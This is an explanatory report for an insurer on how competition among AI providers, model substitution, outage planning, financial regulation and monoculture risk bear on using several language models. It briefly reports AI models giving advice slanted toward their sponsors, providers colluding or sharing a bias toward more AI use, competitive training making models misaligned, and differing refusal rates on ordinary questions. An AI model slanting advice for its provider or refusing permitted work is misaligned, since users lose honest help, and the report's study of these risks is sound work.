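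Each company sells to 25% of patients if both stay silent and 34% if both reveal. But a company that reveals alone sells to only 20%, while its silent rival sells to 40%, so both stay silent. If they colluded, they would reveal everything and patients would be better off.

The problem disappears if each company can also reveal how well its rival's drug works. Gentzkow and Kamenica proved that competition is guaranteed to give the listener at least as much information as collusion, whatever the advisers want, if and only if any one adviser could always supply the missing information alone. An insurer that asks each provider only about its own model's weaknesses doesn't meet this condition, so it should ask about competitors' models as well.

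### When the slants cancel out

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, applied this theory to AI providers. They showed that a user can do about as well with several self-interested providers as with one that fully shares the user's aims, as long as some weighted average of the providers' aims comes close to the user's. In symbols, there must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

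|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every choice the user could make and every state of the world. Here U₁ to Uₖ measure how much each provider values the outcome, u is its value to the user, and ε is the largest error. The user never has to know the weights.

In their example, a doctor consults models sponsored by drug companies. Each model recommends good treatments, other things being equal, but favours its sponsor's drug. To illustrate with invented numbers, three patients look alike to the doctor, but one would do best on drug A, one on drug B and one on drug C. A patient gains 10 points from the right drug and 6 from either of the others. Each company values the patients' benefit as the doctor does, but also gains 12 points for every prescription of its own drug.

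For the patient who needs drug B, the scores are as follows.

| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Value to company A | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| Value to company B | 6 | 22 | 6 |
| Value to company C | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| Average of the three companies | 10 | 14 | 10 |

The average always equals the patient's benefit plus 4, so it ranks the drugs exactly as the doctor would. The error ε is zero, even though companies A and C would both choose the wrong drug.

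Now suppose the doctor tests all three models and uses only the best one. The next table shows the total points for all three patients under different kinds of advice.

| Advice | Patients | Company A | Company B | Company C | Companies' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A for everyone | 22 | 58 | 22 | 22 | 102 |
| Drug B for A's patient and B's, drug C for C's | 26 | 26 | 50 | 38 | 114 |
| The right drug for each | 30 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 126 |

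If company A were alone, its model could recommend drug A for everyone, and the doctor would have no reason to object, since any single drug gives 22 points. Once company B enters, it can win the doctor with the advice in the second row and raise its score from 22 to 50. Company C can then raise its score from 38 to 42 by offering honest advice. After that, no company can win the doctor back, because no other advice is as good for the patients.

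Slanted advice can't be a stable outcome of competition here. Whatever the doctor prescribes, the three companies share 36 points from sales, so their combined total is three times the patients' benefit plus 36. If the patients get less than 30, the combined total is below 126 and at least one company has less than 42. That company would gain by offering honest advice, which the doctor would choose.

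### Three guarantees

Collina and colleagues proved three versions of the result. All three require the weighted average to come close to the user's aims, and they assume that the providers fix their models first and that the user knows how each model behaves.

| What the user does | What else has to be true | What the user gets in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Consults every model and draws the right conclusions | One fully aligned model could lead the user to the best choice | Within 2ε of what that model would achieve |
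| Consults every model, reports honest estimates and usually picks the option that looks best | One fully aligned model could give the user nearly correct estimates of every option | Within 2ε of the best possible result, less allowances for wrong estimates and imperfect choices |
| Tests every model, then uses only the best one | Nothing | Within 2ε of what a fully aligned model would achieve |

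The guarantee for a user who sometimes chooses badly seems the most realistic of the guarantees, but it is very weak. With three drugs and no alignment error, the formula guarantees a result within half the scale of the best one only after more than 10²⁰ rounds of conversation. Real conversations might do far better than this worst case, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

The version in which the user tests the models and keeps one is more useful to the insurer, because the insurer can already compare models on closed claims. None of the three covers a majority vote. If each drug company's model named its sponsor's drug, the vote would end in a three-way tie.

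### What the experiments tested

Collina and colleagues first tested whether a weighted average of many imperfect models comes closer to a person's views than any single model does. For ethical judgements, GPT-4.1-mini stood in for the person and scored 1,000 situations from right to wrong. 100 versions of the same model, each with differently worded instructions, stood in for the AI providers. The best weighted combination's error was about 52% lower than the best single version's. For films, the target was real viewers' average ratings, and the error was about 75% lower. A plain average of the 100 versions did worse than the best single version on films, so the improvement there depended on the weighting.

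The opinion polls are a better test because they involve real people's answers and nine different language models. The best combination of models again matched people's answers more closely than the best single model did, and the match generally improved as the researchers added models.

These results make the condition more plausible, but the ethics and film tests made it easier to meet. Rewording one model's instructions produces errors scattered around a common target, while a company that wants sales biases its advice in one direction. The tests also measured average error, but the theorems depend on the largest error. A combination could match someone's views on 999 questions and fail badly on the one where a provider has money at stake.

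The simulations did include competition between five or six imaginary providers, which took turns improving their offers to a user who picked the best. The user always did at least as well as the theory guaranteed, sometimes exactly that well, and in most cases gained a lot when a second provider joined the first. According to the conference abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition didn't always help when the weighted-average condition failed. The providers were tables of numbers, with no language models trying to persuade anyone and no companies deciding how to train them, so the central claim about how real providers would behave remains untested.

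### Remove a company, or let the others agree

Suppose company C stops offering a model, though doctors can still prescribe its drug. The average of A's and B's aims now gives drugs A and B 6 extra points each and drug C none. The error ε rises to 3, so the theorems guarantee only a result within 6 points of the ideal 10 for each patient. All three guarantees are now worthless, because the doctor could do better by giving everyone the same drug.

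The advice would stay honest in this example, though. If A's model recommended drug A for C's patient, company B would gain by correcting the mistake and winning over the doctor. The condition guarantees good advice but isn't always necessary, since one rival that loses from biased advice may be enough. If B left as well, A could go back to recommending drug A for everyone.

With C gone, an agreement between A and B would harm patients. Honest advice gives A and B 42 points each. If they agreed that C's patient would get drug A half the time and drug B the other half, each would get 44, and the patients' total would fall from 30 to 26. The theorems assume that each provider acts alone, so none of the three guarantees holds under an agreement, even if every company takes part. In this example, though, coordination is dangerous when it leaves out a provider whose interests would have balanced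 the others'. If A, B and C all took part and maximised their combined score, they would still choose honest advice, because 126 is the highest total available.

Companies may coordinate without talking to each other. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) modelled online platforms and sellers that each tried to maximise profit from customers who shop through AI agents. Without communicating, the platforms and sellers converged on strategies that jointly exploited the agents' weaknesses. This is only suggestive for AI providers, because they are direct rivals and platforms and sellers aren't. Providers could also have less reason to compete if the same investors own shares in several of them.

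### Add a wish that every provider shares

Suppose the doctor also has to decide whether to order AI monitoring for each patient. Monitoring would help one patient by 3 points and harm each of the other two by 1 point through wasted time and false alarms. Every provider gains 4 points from every order, whichever model the doctor uses, because monitoring makes doctors more used to relying on AI.

Without advice, the doctor orders monitoring for all three, for a total benefit of 1 point. Honest advice would raise that to 3. But each provider gets 13 points if the doctor monitors everyone (1 + 3 × 4) and only 7 if the doctor monitors the right patient (3 + 4). No provider gains by offering honest advice, and adding ten more providers with the same wish would not change that. All three guarantees fail because every average of the providers' aims contains the same bias.

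The outcome would change if only the provider of the chosen model earned money from the orders. A provider the doctor passed over would then get 1 point while the doctor monitored everyone, and 7 if it won the doctor over with honest advice. So competition can remove a bias when the providers are competing for the same sale, but not when a sale by one benefits them all.

Competition might even create shared biases, since every provider has a reason to supply flattery or confidence if customers reward it. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports experiments in which training language models to succeed in competitive markets, such as sales and election campaigns, made them misaligned.

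This is probably the most serious weakness for an insurer, which may well ask its models whether to replace human assessors or how many models should check each claim. Every provider has an interest in the answer, so asking a fourth wouldn't help. The insurer should ask somebody who doesn't sell AI, and test the answer on its own claims.

### Let the doctor stop comparing

A doctor who uses company A's model out of habit gets 22 points instead of 30, however honest the other models are. Owning several subscriptions doesn't by itself put pressure on any provider. The guarantee for a user who tests the models and keeps the best one depends on the user doing both well. That may be hard for a doctor, who rarely learns how a patient would have done on a different drug. It is easier for the insurer, at least for claims whose right outcome it knows.

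Consulting every adviser isn't enough either if the advisers ignore each other. Collina and colleagues give an example with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, in which the judge's aims are exactly the sum of the two lawyers' aims. Each lawyer plans as if the other didn't exist. The judge listens to both and scores 5/3 on average, when the best possible score is 2. The judge would have scored the same by convicting everyone without hearing either lawyer.

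The doctor's comparison can also go out of date. If company A wins the doctor with honest advice and then quietly updates its model to recommend drug A for everyone, its score rises from 42 to 58 until the doctor tests again. All three guarantees assume fixed models, which Collina and colleagues defend by arguing that training a new one is expensive. But a provider can change a model's standing instructions in minutes, as the Grok incidents showed. The insurer should therefore retest after announced updates and also run some tests at times the provider can't predict.

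### One model for many customers

The doctor in these examples is the only customer. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users with different aims. If providers can tailor their models to each user, a similar guarantee holds for every user. The guarantee covers only information that the relevant providers have in common, so a provider may still withhold something only it knows. Only some group of providers has to meet the condition.

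If each provider has to offer everyone the same model, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose one provider wants insurers to know what repairs should cost but cares more about keeping garages from knowing, and a second provider wants the reverse. Either would lose more than it gained by informing everyone, so both may offer models that give nobody useful information. A stricter condition, that each provider's aims are a weighted sum of the users' aims, restores the guarantee if the providers can reveal everything they know. But one new user with different interests can make it fail again.

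The paper also tested both conditions on opinion polls, with groups of Americans as the users and language models as the providers. The models' answers fitted the stricter condition less well, with errors roughly 30–40% larger. Some groups were harder to match than others, and among political groups, people who called themselves very conservative were always the hardest. A market can therefore serve a few users badly even when it serves most of them well.

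An insurer that connects its software to a provider's standard model is closer to the case where every customer gets the same model. It can't assume that providers' competition for other customers will produce good advice about car repairs. A large insurer could ask several providers to bid to supply a version tuned to its own claims, and award the contract based on a test that none of them has seen.

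## Keep a substitute ready to take over

An insurer that reaches its models through a router can switch models by editing the one line of code that names the model. Getting the claims system to work as well as before usually takes longer, because engineers chose the instructions, tools, answer format and tests to suit the old model and have to redo some of that work.

In October 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working system during the past year while keeping the software around it. Among those companies, 70% needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering and 36% needed more than a month, as Marshall reported in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (2026). Only 13% found the swap close to a change of settings, while 45% either had to rework their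 software after performance dropped or went back to the old model.

An insurer can't go back to a model that a provider has retired or a government has banned. On the other hand, the survey didn't ask why companies had swapped models, and an insurer that lost its model overnight would presumably accept a rougher replacement and so have one in place sooner.

### What engineers fitted to the old model

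Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told VentureBeat that engineers tailor their software to the model they start with, and then "a new model just maybe acts differently". Kus expects the largest differences to come from the harness, the code that gives a model its instructions and controls which tools it can use. Box therefore tests models and harnesses in pairs.

Fine-tuning adds to the work of switching models because it doesn't carry over. PayPal decided to fine-tune less, partly because it would have to repeat the work for each new model. Systems of AI agents that carry out long tasks are probably even harder to move. VentureBeat's *Claude's next enterprise battle is not models, it's the agent control plane* argues that a company can replace a model more easily than the system that runs its agents.

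Models also differ in how often they decline to answer. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month, mainly for call centres. The old model replied that it couldn't answer 11.7% of Verint's own test questions, compared with 1.1% for one candidate, which was also right more often. If the insurer sends such cases to its assessors, a similar change would reduce the number they receive from 117 claims a day to 11. The insurer's new model might be better at reading claims, or it might just guess more. Safety filters vary too, so a substitute might refuse to describe injury photographs that the old model accepted.

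The evidence is mixed on whether a substitute model needs a new prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each question. Verint tried adapting its Claude prompt for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite by hand, with Amazon's optimising tool and with another automatic method. None of the results was clearly better than the original. But in *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) report that they had to rework and retest their prompts as new model versions arrived, and found the models getting "smarter in some ways, but dumber in others". Verint's task may have been easier to move because the model only had to answer from documents supplied with the question. The insurer should try the old prompt on the substitute before paying anyone to rewrite it.

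### Several models but no spare

Surveys suggest that most large companies already use several models. A widely repeated figure is that 81% use three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) is the source. It is a survey of 100 senior managers at very large companies by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns part of OpenAI. The managers weren't a random sample, and the figure covers models "in testing or production". Including models in testing can raise such figures considerably. In the same survey, 44% of companies used Anthropic's models in production, but more than 63% used them in testing or production.

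Usage data from the monitoring company Datadog do not have that problem. *Companies spread AI across multiple models amid failures* (Knowles, 2026) reports that 69% of Datadog customers with AI in production run three or more models, although a customer's models could all come from one provider, such as OpenAI.

A company with three AI providers may still have no substitute for any of them. Wang and colleagues found that companies choose different models for different jobs, with OpenAI ahead in customer support and Anthropic in software development and data analysis. If an insurer decides claims with Claude and answers customers' questions with GPT, it pays two providers but may never have run its claims prompt on GPT. An outage at either provider would then stop part of the insurer's work.

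Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied what happens when programmers must switch models. Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved programs off models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired, and compared their dates with the official shutdown dates. An estimated 82% of the changes came after the shutdown. Of these late changes, 27% came within a month of the shutdown and 55% within three months.

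Kim goes too far in describing the programs as already failing by then. Two people read a sample of the late changes and classed only 40% as repairs to a working system, and some of the other programs may not have been in use. Public code also includes many hobby projects, although the popular ones were no quicker.

Most of the changes were small. Programs that only sent a prompt needed a median of six new lines, those with tools or agents needed 63, and those with fine-tuned models needed 693. These counts can't be compared directly with the weeks reported in VentureBeat's survey because they leave out the time spent checking the result. Many programmers may not have checked much, since only 4.5% of their notes mentioned a set of tests.

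Changes were late nearly as often with a router or similar layer in place (about 70%) as without one (72%). The median change added 20 new lines in programs with a layer and eight in programs without, perhaps because larger programs are more likely to have one. These medians don't support Kim's conclusion that a layer at least makes the change smaller. Of the changes that named a new model, 8% moved to another provider and 16% added a second provider.

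About 8% of the genuine changes followed a silent failure, in which the program hid the error. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model became unavailable. A claims system that treats a missing answer as "pay" or "refuse" could likewise give every claim the same decision for weeks. It should stop and alert somebody when an answer is missing.

### Choose a substitute for each task

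In *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, Tauschek (2026) advises companies to first decide, for each task, how quickly it has to resume and what should happen when its model is unavailable. The insurer's list might look like this.

| Task | How long it can wait | Substitute | If the substitute fails too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to drivers stranded on a motorway | A minute | Another provider's model, with an automatic switch | Call-centre staff |
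| Approving hire cars and urgent repairs | An hour or two | Another provider's model, which a manager switches on | Assessors decide by hand |
| Sorting incoming documents | Half a day | An open-weight model on the insurer's own computers | A queue |
| Deciding ordinary claims | A day | A tested model from another provider, for anything longer than an outage | A queue, then assessors |
| Drafting routine emails | Several days | An older model from the same provider | Standard templates |

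An older model from the same provider can stand in for one that is withdrawn, as one did in the June 2026 suspension. Its prompt will probably need less work, but the provider may retire it first.

No provider can switch off the insurer's own copy of an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run subject to its licence. But the insurer then has to own or rent the computers and employ people to maintain them, which is a lot to pay for equipment that stands idle most of the year. The expense is easier to justify if the model also does some everyday work.

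Such a model can be good enough for a narrow task. Verint started with 11 candidates that had passed its checks on privacy, bias, licensing and cost. It dropped two open-weight models from OpenAI because they couldn't reliably produce answers in the required format. It dropped three others because it couldn't be confident that they were more accurate than the model it was replacing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was too slow. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored best on accuracy but was available in only one of the four regions outside the United States that Verint listed. Verint's main choice was Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B, which was cheaper, could run in all four, and was an estimated six to ten percentage points more accurate than the old model. The old model was small and dated from about two years earlier, so this doesn't show that an open-weight model could replace the best commercial ones.

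Verint also had a language model mark the answers, and checked its marks against human judgement. On its own questions, the best automatic method accepted about 38% of the answers that people had judged wrong, with a 90% interval of 19% to 58%. Casey and colleagues corrected for this in their estimates. The insurer can mark decisions on closed claims without a model, but it would need people to read a sample of letters.

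### Keep it in working order

The substitute needs its own prompt and test results, stored with the date and exact model version. The model's name should be in a settings file, because 94% of the model changes Kim examined involved editing the program itself, and about a quarter involved three or more files. Engineers should also check the model's other settings before a switch, because some of the new models in Kim's sample rejected a limit on answer length that the old ones had accepted.

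Sending the substitute a small share of live work, say 5% of claims, reveals connection problems, such as an expired password or an unpaid bill, before the substitute has to take over. The payments company Form3 goes further and runs its services on several clouds at once, according to Wraight (2026) in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

A substitute that handles 50 claims a day has to handle 1,000 after a switch. Providers limit how many requests each customer can send, and an account with little use may have a low limit. The insurer should agree in advance on a limit at least 20 times its normal use of the substitute, and preferably higher in case of a backlog. After a three-hour outage with no working substitute, about 125 claims are waiting. Clearing them in the next three hours means handling 83 claims an hour instead of the usual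 42.

The last step is to rehearse the switch. Tauschek recommends disabling a provider on purpose and checking how long the switch takes, how good the answers are, what they cost and how the work returns to the main provider. The return is easy to forget, and a claim that was half processed when the main model failed could go through twice. The insurer can avoid paying twice by giving each payment a unique number, which the bank accepts only once.

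Staff also need to be able to read the emergency instructions. When Amazon's S3 storage service failed in 2017, it took down part of the system Amazon used to tell customers about outages. Facebook's outage in 2021 also disabled internal tools, which slowed the repair. The insurer should keep its instructions and telephone numbers somewhere that doesn't depend on the same login or cloud.

### Avoid joining the rush

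When one provider goes down, its customers may all move to the others within minutes. Suppose three equally popular services each run at 75% of capacity and one fails. If its requests move evenly to the other two, each receives 112.5 requests for every 100 it can answer and has to refuse one in nine.

Automatic retries make this much worse. If every customer's software tries a refused request up to three more times, each service receives about 237 attempts for every 100 it can answer. One request in nine still fails in the end, because retrying adds no capacity. Turning requests away also generally uses some of the service's computing power, and when it does, more than one in nine will fail.

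Tauschek suggests several ways to limit the damage. A circuit breaker is a rule in the insurer's software that temporarily stops it sending requests to a failing service. A queue holds work that can wait, and saved checkpoints let an agent resume a long task without starting again. The insurer can also help itself and everyone else by switching only the tasks that need it. If it moved ordinary claims during a one-hour outage, they would compete with requests from its own stranded drivers when the surviving service was most crowded.

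Of these measures, only reserved capacity gives the insurer a claim on the surviving service, and the insurer should check what the contract promises. A high request limit only permits the insurer to send requests, which may still fail if the provider hasn't set machines aside.

### Calculate the remaining downtime

Suppose each of two services is down 0.5% of the time, or 43.8 hours a year. Both are down together for about 0.2 hours a year if their outages are independent, and for about 8.9 hours if a fifth of each service's downtime has a shared cause. Tauschek describes such a case in June 2025, when several of Cloudflare's services failed for almost two and a half hours because they relied on storage that went down with Google Cloud.

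These figures are for an instant switch that always works. The next table allows for delayed or failed switches, assuming that the main service's downtime comes in 30 outages a year, 24 of which don't affect the substitute.

| Arrangement | Hours a year with no working model |
|---|---|
| One service | 43.8 |
| Two services, independent outages | 0.2 |
| Two services, a fifth of downtime shared | 8.9 |
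| Same, but a person takes 15 minutes to make each switch | 14.9 |
| Same as the third row, but the switch fails a quarter of the time | 17.6 |
| Same as the third row, but the router is down 0.1% of the time | 17.7 |

If switching to the substitute fails a quarter of the time, it adds about as much downtime as all the shared causes together. The insurer can't do much about a network company that serves both providers, but it can rehearse the switch until it works. A router that is down 0.1% of the time adds a similar amount of downtime, unless the insurer can bypass it.

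### What financial rules require

European Union law requires financial companies to do some of this. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, covers the technology suppliers of banks, insurers and similar firms. For any technology service that supports a critical or important function, a firm must have a documented and sufficiently tested exit plan. It must also identify alternatives and be able to move the work and data to another provider or in-house without disrupting its business. An insurer that decides claims with an AI model would probably have to meet these requirements for the model.

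Before signing a contract for such a service, a firm must consider under DORA whether the provider would be hard to replace, and whether the firm would end up with several contracts with the same provider or closely connected providers. It must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, including different providers, but DORA doesn't require it to use two. The firm must also consider long chains of subcontractors, and doing so might reveal an arrangement like Anthropic's lease of a rival's data centre.

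The contract has to include a transition period in which the provider keeps the service running while the customer moves. This could help a lot when a provider retires a model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, and a swap that takes more than a month would use over half of it. Kim found that 89% of the changes away from Anthropic's models came after the shutdown, compared with 13% for an OpenAI interface that had a year's notice. Programmers had to rewrite their code to leave that interface, which may also have made them plan ahead. But a transition clause can't keep a model running when a government orders it shut down immediately.

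DORA also lets EU regulators supervise the most important suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, which ESMA announced in *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), has 19 companies. They include cloud, data-centre and network companies and suppliers of financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). Officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that direct supervision was likely to extend to specialist AI developers, as Business Quarter reported in *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

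The United Kingdom has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties, suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. It began on 13 July 2026 with the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Verdict reports that these suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three others, bringing the total to nine. None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. A committee of MPs has said the government may need to consider adding specific AI firms, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

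When an insurer rents Claude through Amazon, regulators therefore supervise Amazon but not Anthropic. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) makes clear that firms are still responsible for checking their suppliers, managing the risks and planning for failures, even when regulators supervise the host.

### Count the running costs

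A second provider means a second contract, security review and privacy review. For a critical function under DORA, it also means another entry in the firm's register of suppliers, more audit rights to exercise and another exit plan to test. Companies seem to dislike this sort of work. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 65% preferred to buy AI products from established suppliers when they could, partly because purchasing was simpler.

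Suppose that keeping a substitute for the claims model takes the insurer this much staff time, at £500 a day.

| Work | Days in the first year | Days in later years |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, security and privacy reviews | 15 | 5 |
| Writing the prompt and tests | 20 | 0 |
| Retesting after three model changes a year | 15 | 15 |
| Two rehearsals | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 54 | 24 |
| Cost | £27,000 | £12,000 |

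If the substitute is also down for a fifth of the main model's downtime and the switch is instant, it prevents 34.9 hours of downtime a year. About 1,450 claims are then no longer delayed, at a cost of roughly £19 each in the first year and £8 each after that. That is very little to help somebody stranded on a motorway, but a lot to save the owner of a dented car an hour or two. The same £12,000 also protects against losing the main model for weeks, which could easily be worth more than the benefit of covering short outages.

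Keeping a substitute also means that one more company holds customers' data. The insurer can remove names and addresses from the claims it uses for testing and agree with the second provider on how soon it will delete them. Renting the substitute through a cloud company that already holds the insurer's files may avoid adding another company, but an outage there could make both the files and the substitute unavailable. Running an open-weight model on the insurer's own computers avoids both problems, as long as somebody keeps those computers secure.

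## Consider what happens when everyone spreads in the same way

An insurer with a tested substitute model has protected itself, but its competitors will probably choose from the same short list. If all the insurers use the same few models, each can be safer than before while it becomes more likely that they will all fail at once.

Suppose a storm causes a kind of damage that no model was trained on. Each of the five models on the market has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it. Ten insurers either use one model each or take a majority vote among three.

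| What the insurers use | Chance that a given insurer is wrong | Chance that all ten are wrong | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model each, with two insurers on each model | 10% | 0.001% | 1.0 |
| A vote among the same three models | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.28 |
| A vote among three models, with a different trio for each insurer | 2.8% | 0.046% | 0.28 |

If all ten insurers move from one model each to the same vote, each is wrong about a quarter as often, but they are 2,800 times more likely to be wrong together. Whether the shared vote is better overall depends on how harm grows with the number of insurers that are wrong. If harm is proportional to that number, the shared vote is clearly better. If it grows with the square, the two arrangements are equally bad, and if it grows with the cube, the shared vote is three times worse. Having the insurers use different trios of models is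 at least as good as the shared vote in all three cases, and much better in the last two.

### The same dilemma in banking

*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) examines this problem in banking. In its model, banks divide their money among assets that occasionally lose a great deal, and a bank fails if its losses exceed its capital. With two banks and two assets, each bank is safest holding half of each asset. But then both banks own the same things, so they fail together. If each concentrates on a different asset, each is more likely to fail, but both are less likely to fail at once.

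The expected cost to society depended largely on how much risk the banks took and how much their holdings differed. Beale and colleagues suggested that regulators could encourage banks to diversify in different ways. Harvard's *A plan for better banking* (2011) describes the dilemma for regulators, which is that making individual banks safer may make the whole system more dangerous.

Banks have little reason to solve this themselves. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* points out that a bank doesn't take into account the risk it creates for others by becoming more like them. Managers also have a personal reason to copy other banks, since they are unlikely to lose their jobs for doing badly when everyone else does too. Similarly, a manager at an insurer who picks the three best-known AI providers can easily defend that choice after a failure.

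Insurers had a version of this problem before language models, because many of them rely on the same few commercial catastrophe models. *A simulation of the insurance industry* found that using too few of these models made insurers more likely to default.

The comparison with banking leaves out the accuracy that an insurer can lose by using less common models. A bank can choose among thousands of assets, but an insurer may find only three models that are good enough. If it replaces two of them with less common ones that are each wrong 20% of the time, its vote's error rate rises from 2.8% to 7.2%. The extra errors affect its own customers, while much of the benefit goes to other insurers' customers.

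### When a better ranking makes both employers worse off

Sharing a model can do harm even if nothing unusual happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied two employers who each hire one person from the same applicants, in random order. Each employer can rely on its own recruiter or on a more accurate ranking that both can buy.

In an example with invented numbers, one of three applicants is outstanding and the other two are useless. Each recruiter ranks the applicants correctly half the time and randomly otherwise. The shared AI ranking is correct 65% of the time and random otherwise.

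| What the employers use | Each employer's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 45.8% | 91.7% |
| Only one uses the shared ranking | 52.1% with the shared ranking, 42.1% without | 94.2% |
| Both use the shared ranking | 44.2% | 88.3% |

Each employer does better with the shared ranking, whatever the other does. But when both use it, both do worse than if it had never existed. If the ranking puts the outstanding applicant last, both employers miss that person, who would have had a second chance with a separate recruiter.

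Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if two conditions hold, some ranking more accurate than the recruiters will have this effect, however accurate the recruiters are. One is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The other is that an employer who chooses second does better when the first employer's ranking is less accurate. The problem goes away if the shared ranking is good enough, which in this example means correct at least 75% of the time.

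The loss may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that, in the hiring market it models, monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) describe a related result, that the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as what employers achieve when they can choose freely between shared and independent rankings. That limit would still allow a serious loss, but Hedden and Raghavan say the loss is usually much smaller.

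This result matters when insurers compete for the same careful drivers. It doesn't apply to claims, because one insurer's correct payment doesn't leave another insurer worse off.

### People whom every system gets wrong

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examines cases that every available system got wrong. It covers 11 datasets and commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, with three systems for each kind of task. On one set of photographs of faces, the best system misread the emotion 15.6% of the time, and all three were wrong 6.6% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong 1.6% of the time. The researchers easily labelled sample photographs that all three systems had misread.

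Progress mostly helped people who already had a system that worked for them. When one system improved from one year to the next, only about 10% of the improvement came on cases that the other two both got wrong, although those cases made up 27% of the mistakes it could have corrected. For example, Amazon's system corrected 303 of its mistakes on one set of reviews, and in each case at least one rival had already been right. These systems date from 2020 to 2022, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

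*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found in tests that training systems on the same data reliably caused the same people to get bad results from all of them. Building systems on the same underlying model had mixed effects, which depended heavily on how the developers adapted it. Two insurers that rent the same model but give it different instructions may therefore reject somewhat different people.

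Sharing a group of models can reduce this problem or make it worse. Drivers can't take a claim to another insurer, but they can apply to other insurers for a policy. Suppose 1,000 good drivers each apply to three insurers, and each of three models would wrongly refuse 100 of them. The last column shows the earlier common-cause example, in which 50 of those mistakes are the same for every model.

| How the three insurers decide | Wrong refusals by each insurer | Refused by all three, independent errors | Refused by all three, shared flaw |
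|---|---|---|---|
| All use the same model | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Each uses a different model | 100 | 1 | 50 |
| Each picks one of the three models at random for every driver | 100 | 18 | 57 |
| All use the same majority vote | 28, or 58 with the shared flaw | 28 | 58 |

If the insurers had all been using one model, a shared vote would be a great improvement. If each had been using a different one, the shared vote would reduce mistakes but make the remaining ones much harder for drivers to escape. With independent errors, the shared vote would leave 28 drivers unable to get a policy anywhere, 27 of whom would have found one if the insurers had kept their separate models. With the shared flaw, the arrangement makes little difference, because every insurer refuses at least 50 of the same drivers unless the insurers all use something other than these models.

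Hedden and Raghavan argue that critics exaggerate this danger. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will be without a job whether or not the employers share a ranking. The runner-up at one employer can be the first choice at the next. A single ranking can also make discrimination easier to find, because the results depend on one algorithm instead of many.

That answer is good for jobs but weaker for insurance. Hedden and Raghavan accept that more people succeed under separate systems if every firm takes anyone who scores above a fixed threshold. They treat this as a special case because it implies that more jobs exist. But an insurer can sell another policy to a good driver without taking one from somebody else, and a lender can often make another good loan.

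Hedden and Raghavan also defend the shared vote. In their simulation, employers chose from 1,000 applicants using one shared estimate of each applicant's quality, their own separate estimates, or the average of all the separate estimates. The shared average did best, closely followed by separate estimates, and a single shared estimate did worst. However, the average did better partly because every employer had contributed an independent estimate, whereas ten insurers that buy the same three models have only three estimates to average.

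They think the most compelling objection may be that a shared system stops learning about unfamiliar options. In another simulation, 1,000 people in turn chose between two options, and each picked the one with the better record so far. An unlucky start could make everyone abandon the better option. Together, the people identified the better option more often when they were split into several separate groups, each with its own record. Similarly, if every insurer's models rate a new repair method as unreliable, nobody pays for it and nobody learns whether it works.

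### The argument against index funds

Critics of index funds make a different complaint about spreading money widely. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the S&P 500, so the managers of the largest funds, including BlackRock and Vanguard, have become major shareholders in competing companies, which economists call common ownership.

Suppose a fare cut would earn one airline $10 million and cost its rivals $12 million. A shareholder who owns only that airline wants the cut, but an investor with equal stakes in all of them would lose money. That investor may discourage such cuts just by putting less pressure on managers to compete. Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz (2023) found in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* that managers' pay depended less on their own company's performance in industries with more common ownership.

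*Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that common ownership raised fares on the average US airline route by 3% to 7%. The paper also examined BlackRock's 2009 purchase of the fund manager Barclays Global Investors, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to fares. Fares rose more on the routes where the deal was expected to increase common ownership most.

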